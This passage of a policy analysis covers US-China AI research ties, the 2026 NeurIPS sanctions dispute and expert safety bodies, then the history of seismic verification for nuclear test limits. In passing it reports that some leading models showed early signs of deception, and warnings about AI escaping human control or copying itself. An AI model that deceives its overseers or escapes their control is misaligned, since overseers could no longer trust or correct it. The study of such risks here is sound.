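People who study in one country and work in the other form a second kind of tie. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a research centre, traced the education and current jobs of 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40 per cent of the total, and compared them with a smaller group from 2022. The table combines figures from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* and InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The last row follows from the others.

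| | 2022 authors | 2025 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers traced | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese graduates who work abroad, as a share of everyone traced | 20% | 18% |

China has overtaken the United States as a place of work mainly by training far more researchers and keeping more of them. Chinese graduates who work abroad connect the two communities, and they make up almost as large a share of the field as before, with about 630 in the 2022 sample and about 1,830 in the 2025 sample. The United States remains their main destination. According to InfoCom, their share of American-based researchers has risen by four percentage points.

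These figures have weaknesses. Ma and Yang could trace only authors who keep a public record of their education and employment, and one conference cannot represent the whole field. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe enduring American strength built on Chinese talent. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, describes a Stanford University report which found that the flow of AI experts into the United States had slowed to a trickle, suggesting that this supply may be shrinking. Both can be right, since the first concerns people who arrived years ago and the second concerns new arrivals.

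The movement of researchers is also lopsided. In the Carnegie China sample, 97 per cent of the researchers who work in China took their first degrees there, compared with 34 per cent for the United States. Few foreign researchers go to China, so personal ties between the two communities depend almost entirely on Chinese researchers who live abroad, and both governments have made life harder for them.

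The first Trump administration launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage. It ran until 2022 and ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. The United States also restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. China has adopted rules that let it keep citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they break export controls in a way that threatens national industrial or technological security. The News' *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities* reports that regulators barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they reviewed its sale to Meta.

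These measures also affect people they do not directly cover. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at another American university said that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find. Wagner found subtler caution in a preliminary sample of computer science papers. After 2018, authors in China used fewer security-related words in their titles and abstracts, while the rest of the world used more. The researchers in China may have changed their topics, or only how they describe them.

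### The NeurIPS sanctions episode

A conference rule can quickly break ties between the two research communities. The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the NeurIPS conference, is based in California and must obey American sanctions law. On 23 March 2026 it published a handbook that, according to Caixin Global (2026), explicitly linked paper submissions to sanctions compliance for the first time. The foundation said it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations.

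The law forbids providing such services to those on one list, the Specially Designated Nationals, which the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. But the handbook linked to a search tool that covers a much broader set of restrictions. Anyone who followed the link would have concluded that Huawei, SenseTime and other large Chinese technology companies could no longer submit papers.

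Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days, in a sequence reported by Chinese state media in Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting to it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the largest of these bodies, ended funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and withdrew recognition from papers that the conference accepted (CAST, *Statement*, 2026).

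Some researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore refused to review papers although the rule did not affect her, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

Later on 27 March, four days after the handbook came out, the organisers apologised and replaced the link. They blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said they had not intended to go beyond the law. The apology was still displayed on NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026) at the end of November. The rule remains in a narrower form. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* still excludes anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals list, along with people and institutions that the foundation reasonably believes are affiliated with them.

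After the reversal, the China Computer Federation accepted the explanation, but CAST did not change its decision, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look politically incorrect and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies also began asking the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

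Chinese researchers are still taking part in NeurIPS, though there seems to be no breakdown of the 2026 papers by country yet. The 2026 conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, will give one of the invited talks in Sydney. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes Liu as the first person working at a university or research institute in mainland China to give an invited talk at the main site. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese technology company.

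IJCAI, another large AI conference, provides some evidence about the missing numbers. The China Computer Federation lowered its official ranking of IJCAI, but authors from China still submitted more papers to the 2026 meeting than authors from any other country. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that visa problems then kept many of them from attending. If NeurIPS authors responded similarly, CAST's boycott will have reduced submissions less than the anonymous scientist expected. The comparison is loose, because a lower ranking is a milder penalty than a loss of funding and recognition.

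Lawyers and organisers trying to comply with American law produced the original rule by mistake, without orders from either government. Chinese professional bodies responded before anyone had corrected it. Similar mistakes are likely wherever the penalties for breaking a sanctions rule are far worse than the consequences of excluding someone unnecessarily. Governments can reduce that risk by writing clear exemptions. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under embargo. The reversal allowed engineering journals to keep publishing work from Iran and Cuba.

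### Bridge countries

If direct ties are fragile, researchers in other countries might keep the two communities in contact. Gallo and colleagues looked for such countries among the 30 that publish the most AI research. They plotted each country's z-scores with the United States and with China from 2000 to 2021, with one score for joint papers and another for citations. A computer program then sorted the curves by shape. Two countries are converging if both scores rise and diverging if both fall.

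France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both the United States and China, which makes them bridge countries. The United Kingdom and Germany have moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have done the opposite.

This is reasonable evidence of a trend, and the main pattern held when Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with other kinds of random network. Some countries are close to the line between groups. Australia, for example, moves towards China alone in the main analysis but towards both powers in one of the alternatives. The groups are also based on the direction of change, so a country can be placed in one even if its ties with one side are still weak.

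It is harder to show that these countries connect American and Chinese researchers. One laboratory in Paris may work with Stanford and another with Tsinghua, but they don't link America and China if they never talk to each other. Testing for a connection would require tracking individual researchers or ideas between the two countries, which can't be done with national totals. The data also stop in 2021, before the split that Zhang and colleagues describe, and some of the six countries may since have had to choose a side.

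A country can bring rivals together without fitting this pattern. Singapore counts as moving away from the United States in the data, yet scientists met there to draw up the list of safety priorities named after it. A government that wants to host talks needs both sides' trust and some expertise of its own, and a rise in joint papers is only a rough sign of either.

### Whether close ties help an agreement

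People who have worked together are more likely to agree on what a test result means. Even the American and British institutes disagreed about how Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked in hacking. Researchers who have run experiments with foreign colleagues can settle such differences before diplomats have to. Collaboration may also produce better work. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) examined over 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers and found that American and Chinese researchers have more impact when they collaborate.

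Ties also give each side some view of the other's capabilities. The exchange now runs both ways. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that methods from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had changed practice across the industry. An American official who talks to people familiar with this work is less likely to misjudge the size of the American lead. That would help the two sides discuss a development limit, though Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that rivals who learn they are close may also race harder.

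The main argument against close ties is that they spread know-how between the two countries faster, and more equal rivals have less time to respond to a breakout. Joint papers add little to that spread, since anyone can read them once they are published. Experienced people transfer more, because much of the skill in training a large model is never published. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, then returned to China and co-founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

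Yet keeping such people out would not necessarily slow China. Those who cannot get a visa work somewhere else, and Ma attributes the growing number who stay in China to American barriers as well as to better jobs at home, where pay now comes fairly close to Silicon Valley's. Restricting movement therefore means that China learns less from America but can discover more for itself. By Gan's reasoning, this leaves the United States worse off, because a follower that advances through its own research catches a paused leader sooner than one that depends on copying. The United States would also lose talent, since about two thirds of the leading researchers who work there took their first degrees abroad. There may be a better case for controls on models and technology.

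Academic ties reveal much less about the companies that build frontier AI. People who work on the most advanced systems at OpenAI, Anthropic or Moonshot may publish nothing about that work, in which case these counts leave them out. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning. If that continues, professors will learn less and less from their contacts abroad about what companies there are doing.

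The separation between universities and companies is incomplete, especially in China. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent together contributed 447 of the more than 5,300 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, another leading conference. Liu's talk in Sydney will describe how 300 AI agents spent two months on the later training of a model with roughly 400 billion parameters. Foreign researchers can learn a good deal from such a talk about how Chinese organisations work, but not whether a company is secretly training a larger model.

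Gallo and colleagues believe the future of international research ties may decide whether attempts to regulate AI succeed, but they do not test this. Research ties and agreements may both result from good political relations, in which case more joint papers would not make agreements more likely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that politics increasingly shapes collaboration, which suggests much of the influence runs from governments to scientists.

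The order of events gives little support to the idea that research ties produce agreements. Joint American-Chinese research peaked in 2019, when the two governments had no commitments to each other on AI. Their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and their 2026 incident channel both came after the research network had begun to split, and the channel came six months after the NeurIPS dispute. Two governments can therefore reach modest agreements while ties between their scientists weaken. Scientists who met during the closer years may still have made the later talks easier, since personal contacts can last after joint research declines.

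How much research ties matter probably depends on the type of commitment. Two governments can open a hotline without much help from researchers, and joint papers would not reassure either of them that the other had stopped training larger models. Ties should help most with a testing commitment, which requires people in both countries to agree on methods, apply them the same way and trust each other's results.

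## How scientists from rival countries reach a shared account of the risk

A government that does not understand a new danger cannot know what to ask for in negotiations about it. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on expert influence, bases a theory of international cooperation on this problem. In this theory, ministers who do not understand the danger turn to specialists, and if specialists in rival countries explain it in the same way, their governments may start to want compatible things.

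Haas calls such a network of specialists an epistemic community. Its members share values, an explanation of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. If new evidence undermined their explanation, Haas would expect them to withdraw from the debate, whereas a lobby would carry on.

### From uncertainty to national interest

The process starts when officials face a problem that ordinary political experience does not help them judge. They can guess at a rival's intentions without a scientist, but they need one to predict what an unfamiliar technology will do. It often takes a crisis for them to admit this and ask experts how the problem works and what each course of action is likely to lead to.

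Scientific advice can change what a government thinks is in its interest. Suppose a government treats a powerful open-weight model as a national asset, and its advisers then show that criminals could use the model to shut down the country's power stations. The government may want to restrict such models even if its rival does nothing. If the rival's advisers have reached the same conclusion, the two governments have something to agree on. Experts may also take posts in ministries and international bodies, and Haas thinks cooperation can then outlast the balance of power that first allowed it.

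Haas accepts that experts do not always prevail. Leaders may ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. In one case from the same journal issue, the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the theory had hardly developed since 1992 and that most researchers had examined single cases, so it is unclear how often experts succeed.

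### Pugwash and missile defence

Nuclear arms control is the classic case. In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces it to a community of American experts. Leaders had no experience of a war between nuclear powers, so they relied on these experts' theories and models to imagine one. Adler thinks this explains why the superpowers came to see arms control as the way to cooperate.

The ideas reached Moscow partly through the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 as meetings of leading scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries. In the 1960s the Americans used these contacts to argue against anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. They said that if one side built a defence, the other's cheapest response would be to add enough warheads to overwhelm it. They also argued that if both sides had defences, each would be tempted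 to strike first in a crisis, because a defence works better against a damaged enemy's weakened retaliation than against a full attack.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each of them to two missile defence sites. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examines how much scientists contributed to it, drawing mainly on the work of political scientist Matthew Evangelista. There is good evidence that the American scientists persuaded some of their Soviet colleagues to favour limits. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Before Pugwash, scientists from the two countries had almost no opportunity to discuss security policy with each other.

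It is harder to show that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. According to Physics Today's *Arms control physics the new Soviet connection*, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov helped persuade their government. Prominent scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues, but Rani found very little evidence of what they said. Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials, wanted an arms control success, and may already have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up little by signing the treaty. Rani considers it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed anyway and that the scientists' advice was crucial.

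Soviet leaders already had other reasons to want a treaty, so even if the scientists' advice was crucial, the case partly supports the objection that governments listen only when advice suits them. But leaders who want an agreement still have to decide what to limit, and the scientists had worked out why giving up a defence might make both countries safer, which is not obvious. Their influence was also narrow. Rani doubts that Pugwash had much effect on the limits on offensive weapons that the superpowers agreed at the same time, and those limits probably mattered more to the arms race.

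### Four groups of AI experts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest equivalent to Pugwash. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started them in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants named five red lines, including AI that copies itself autonomously and AI that helps develop weapons. In Venice that September they proposed that developers demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross such lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes the participants' suggestion that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with hacking and biological misuse.

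The Singapore Consensus is a much longer document about research priorities. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), 88 people from 11 countries signed the first edition in 2025. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the current edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, an organisation registered in Beijing. The writers sent a draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds of comments to find points of broad consensus. More than 100 people contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union took part, as did researchers from a Chinese state-linked academy, but the list of contributors includes nobody from a US government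 agency.

Governments have a larger role in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel. Bengio chairs the report, and the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi are among its many named contributors. "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year," Bengio told Transformer when the second edition appeared (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). By then, some leading models had shown early signs of deception and of awareness of their own situation.

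The newest group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and China in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two members are American and two are Chinese, and all 40 serve in a personal capacity. In the panel's preliminary report, published in July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the members affirm broad agreement with the findings but do not have to endorse every point. They warn that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing the risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

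### What the experts agree on

All four groups agree that advanced AI could cause serious harm, both through misuse and through systems that escape human control. They have said less about how large the danger is, when it will arrive and what governments should do.

| Group and latest text | Size of the danger | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues, April 2026 | Unprecedented risk to critical infrastructure and national security | Unskilled groups could use some state-level hacking methods within a year | Joint prevention by governments |
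| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Disruption from hacking; possibly a major biological attack | Hacking within months; biological attack possible within months or years | Research priorities only, with policy out of scope |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Contributors disagree | Contributors disagree | Evidence on safety methods |
| UN panel, July 2026 | Possibly catastrophic | No date in the summary | No policy recommendations |

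The strongest agreement between American and Chinese experts is about misuse in the near future. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that Russell, Yao and Zhang all took part in the London meeting, where the scientists signed the warning about hacking "within a year". Professors from Berkeley and Tsinghua also sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which contains the sentence "A major, AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years." Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, which makes agreement easier because neither side has to describe the other as the danger.

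But two people can sign that sentence even if one puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent and the other at 50. Such differences matter a great deal for a development limit, as Gan showed with a model of a pause. "Within months or years" also covers very different cases, since a government would prepare very differently for an attack next spring than for one in 2031.

Open disagreement between American and Chinese experts about the size or timing of the risk is hard to find. They may agree, but joint statements are a poor place to look for disagreement because they contain only what everyone was willing to sign. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges differences among its contributors, but these could as easily be between two American experts as between an American expert and a Chinese one.

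People disagree more openly about the remedy. The scientists in Venice wanted global standards with penalties. A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. That split was between governments, and there is no sign of it among the scientists who attend the dialogues. But American experts elsewhere favour other remedies. Anthropic, two of whose employees contributed to the Singapore text, wants tighter export controls to lengthen the American lead. Someone can accept the shared diagnosis and still conclude that staying ahead of China is safest, which is a problem for Haas's theory as applied to AI.

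### Whether governments acted on the advice

None of the four groups can yet name a government that clearly changed its policy because of their work. The first International AI Safety Report went to the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration. Later that year, both the American AI Safety Institute and the international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Scientists who gain a place in government can therefore lose it quickly, although some have kept theirs. Jade Leung, for example, moved from an Oxford research centre to become chief technology officer of Britain's institute.

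China Focus attributes the weak influence in Washington partly to the separation between two professional groups. Private foundations pay for most Track II work on AI safety, while think tanks concerned with competition against China advise Congress and the White House. Chinese institutions are closer to the state, so their researchers have more direct influence at home.

Governments received the UN report in Geneva in July 2026. In the consultations beforehand, they ranked building up their own AI capacity first, while most other participants ranked safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States sent a working-level adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared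 politicising the evidence. Leaving out recommendations makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but it also means the report doesn't give officials expert help in working out what to do.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is the best candidate for an example of scientists' influence. The Venice statement had called for experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting, and in July the Singapore group urged the leaders of the main AI powers to agree on sharing information when they met that year. This order of events fits Haas's theory, but it fits equally well with the explanation that both governments were worried about hacking and wanted something to announce. Telling these explanations apart would take evidence of what advisers told each leader, as in the Soviet case.

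### Who takes part, and what they can see and say

People who think AI is harmless rarely attend meetings on extreme risks, so agreement among those who do is weaker evidence than it seems. Many participants also belong to several of the groups. Bengio helped found the International Dialogues, sits on the Singapore steering committee, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Russell, Yao and Zhang belong to the first three. The Singapore text also draws partly on the International AI Safety Report. The four texts are therefore closer to one widely endorsed opinion than to four independent findings.

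The UN panel is the best answer to this objection, since its members come from every region and the General Assembly appointed them. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophe than to the harm existing systems already do, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they say that the panel has not explained how it chose its priorities, and that it smoothed over disagreements its mandate required it to record. Publishing the range of members' estimates would address part of this criticism and show whether American and Chinese members differ.

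Chinese participants may not be free to dissent. Foreign colleagues often cannot tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the government's. Some researchers stayed away from NeurIPS for fear of seeming politically incorrect, and the same fear could affect what Chinese participants sign. Haas's theory depends on experts who can change their minds in public. If signatories must follow an official line, their signatures add little evidence that a statement is true.

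The Soviet government also watched its Pugwash delegation closely and at first tried to use it for propaganda. But at a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them. The surveillance may even have helped, because officials who monitored the meetings learned the American arguments. Government control can also make a Chinese signature useful. If Beijing vets what its scientists sign, a signed warning at least shows what Beijing will tolerate. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, similarly reported Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm".

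The most serious difficulty is that companies hold much of the evidence. Their researchers help write the Singapore Consensus, but they take part as individuals and don't have to share confidential test results. The UN panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about AI's abilities depend heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Outside scientists have even less evidence when companies keep their strongest models for internal use. Casper and Mindermann report that developers increasingly use AI internally to supervise other AI, and want outside authorities to be able to learn about such uses.

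The Pugwash scientists could check each other's claims about risk more easily than AI scientists can. Anyone could follow the argument that missile defences encourage a first strike, and a Soviet physicist could check the reasoning without seeing an American weapon. But a Chinese scientist who wants to check whether an unreleased American model can design a pathogen has to test the model or trust somebody who has.

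## How joint measurement helped limit nuclear tests

After three decades of argument about what instruments could detect, American and Soviet scientists found a way to check each other's claims about nuclear explosions. Each side took its own instruments to the other's test site, and they measured the same explosion together. Supporters of scientific collaboration often cite this work, which ran from 1986 to 1990, as proof that such collaboration can make an agreement verifiable.

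### The tests that the first treaty left out

In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. This Conference of Experts agreed on a network of about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships. The scientists expected the network to identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT.

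Underground tests were the hardest to detect. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive dust that another country can collect, but a deeply buried one may produce only seismic waves, as earthquakes do. The experts had good data from only one such test. When the United States carried out more that autumn, the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. American theorists then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Soviet negotiators, who thought the scientists had settled the matter, suspected the Americans of looking for a way out of an agreement.

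The theorists were right that a cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that a cavity could make the explosion's seismic signal up to 70 times smaller at low frequencies. It also concluded that nobody could secretly build a cavity large enough to fully muffle a ten-kiloton explosion.

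Inspectors could in principle visit the site of a suspicious tremor. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where both superpowers continued testing.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

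In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how the two sides arrived at that number. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state raised the figure to 150 after hearing overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits.

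The treaty placed few constraints on American weapons designers. Very large tests in Nevada had already damaged buildings in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer hold them there. The limit also took effect only in 1976, which left both countries almost two years to test new warheads. Some of the American warheads had yields two to seven times the limit. A companion treaty applied the same limit to nuclear explosions for engineering work such as digging canals.

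After ratification, each country was to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct part of its test sites. But President Carter, who wanted a complete ban, withdrew the treaties from the Senate. The Reagan administration opposed further limits and argued that the existing ones needed better verification. Both countries promised to respect the limit anyway, but they did not exchange the data until June 1988. The dispute over measurement blocked ratification, which delayed the measurements that could have settled the dispute. Rivals drafting an agreement on AI could avoid this problem by exchanging test data before ratification.

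### How a lawful test could look like a violation

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first convert the movement of the ground at many stations into a magnitude, which is a logarithmic measure. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this version for large explosions in Nevada:

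log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits them well. An explosion of the same size therefore has a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh put this difference, known as the bias, at 0.45 magnitude units.

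Suppose the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons. In Nevada, that explosion would have a magnitude of (log₁₀150 + 4.95) / 1.25, or 5.70. In Kazakhstan, its magnitude would be 5.70 + 0.45, or 6.15. An analyst who puts 6.15 into the Nevada formula gets an estimate of about 550 kilotons. From 1977 the US government subtracted a correction of only 0.2. That lowers the magnitude to 5.95 and the estimate to about 310 kilotons, so a test at the legal limit still appears to be about twice the limit.

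The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, later worked out a separate formula for the area where the Soviet Union held them:

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The yield of a test with a magnitude of 6.2 depends heavily on the conversion:

| Method of conversion | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
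|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 631 |
| Nevada formula, official correction of 0.2 | 355 |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.45 | 173 |
| Sykes's formula for the Soviet site | 150 |

The last two estimates differ by 23 kilotons, but neither supports the charge that the Soviet Union tested at twice the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh calculated a mean of about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests. They suspected small errors in the method, and argued that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Sykes found that the largest underground explosion at Shagan River, the relevant part of the site, had a yield of 193 kilotons and took place in July 1973, before the treaty.

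Seismologists could discover the bias without visiting Kazakhstan. Some seismic waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as those calculated from surface waves, which showed that something was wrong with the formula. The United States also had evidence from its own 1965 test in Alaska, where the deep rock is cold too. The explosion was 80 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

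Intelligence about Soviet missiles also supported a larger correction. The CIA had estimated, without using seismology, that new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. The official correction gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for the five relevant Soviet tests before 1976, which matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 lowered those estimates to between 400 and 500 kilotons. This check is weaker than the evidence from surface waves because it assumes that the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full yield.

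### How officials used the uncertainty

The decision to correct for less than half of the bias began as caution. Van der Vink and Paine report that in 1977 an Air Force scientific panel agreed unanimously that some correction was necessary, but chose a low value so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. As a result, lawful tests near the limit would look illegal. The Carter administration protested to Moscow privately, and between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *Nuclear test detection*, an article from the University of Alaska, reports that the accusers put the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons.

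Suspicions of Soviet cheating had some basis. The seismic magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan rose sharply about two years after the 150-kiloton limit took effect, as if the Soviet Union had first complied and then started to cheat. But it may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. When the Office of Technology Assessment used the same method to estimate both countries' yields, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above the limit, as did about the same number of American tests. Random error makes about half of the tests conducted right at the limit appear to exceed it. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, also concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit.

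Officials also misrepresented what random error meant. The government said its estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But a 300-kiloton explosion has only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. Each further illegal test would make at least one reading far above the limit more likely.

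Combining existing methods would have reduced the uncertainty in yield estimates. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is *K*^(1/√n). Two methods with a factor of two give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Combining methods reduces only random error. To remove the bias, seismologists needed to record Soviet explosions whose yields they knew.

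The Reagan administration instead asked for a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration estimated that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic stations could be equally accurate once calibrated. CORRTEX also cannot detect secret tests, because the testing country has to invite the technicians in advance.

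Van der Vink and Paine argue that this limitation was part of CORRTEX's appeal, because talks about it used up time that might have gone into negotiating a complete ban. Their best evidence comes from opponents of a ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues". White House officials privately told Scientific American much the same.

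The administration's behaviour fits this explanation. In 1987 it rejected a congressional proposal for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. Its witnesses dismissed the Office of Technology Assessment's study as flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for some. It also refused to publish the yield figures the Soviet Union had handed over, although there is some evidence that Moscow had agreed to publication.

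Van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for a group that campaigned for a ban, so neither was neutral. They also could not show that every official who doubted Soviet compliance was insincere. But the administration said openly that it wanted to keep testing, and the institutions that judged whether a limit was verifiable opposed further limits. An AI agreement would have the same conflict of interest if a company that opposed a development limit also advised its government on whether anyone could verify it.

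### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said it could not verify a halt. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought private scientists could answer this objection by placing seismometers around the test sites. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls that the plan had to cover both countries because nobody would have paid for a project that seemed to favour the Soviet Union.

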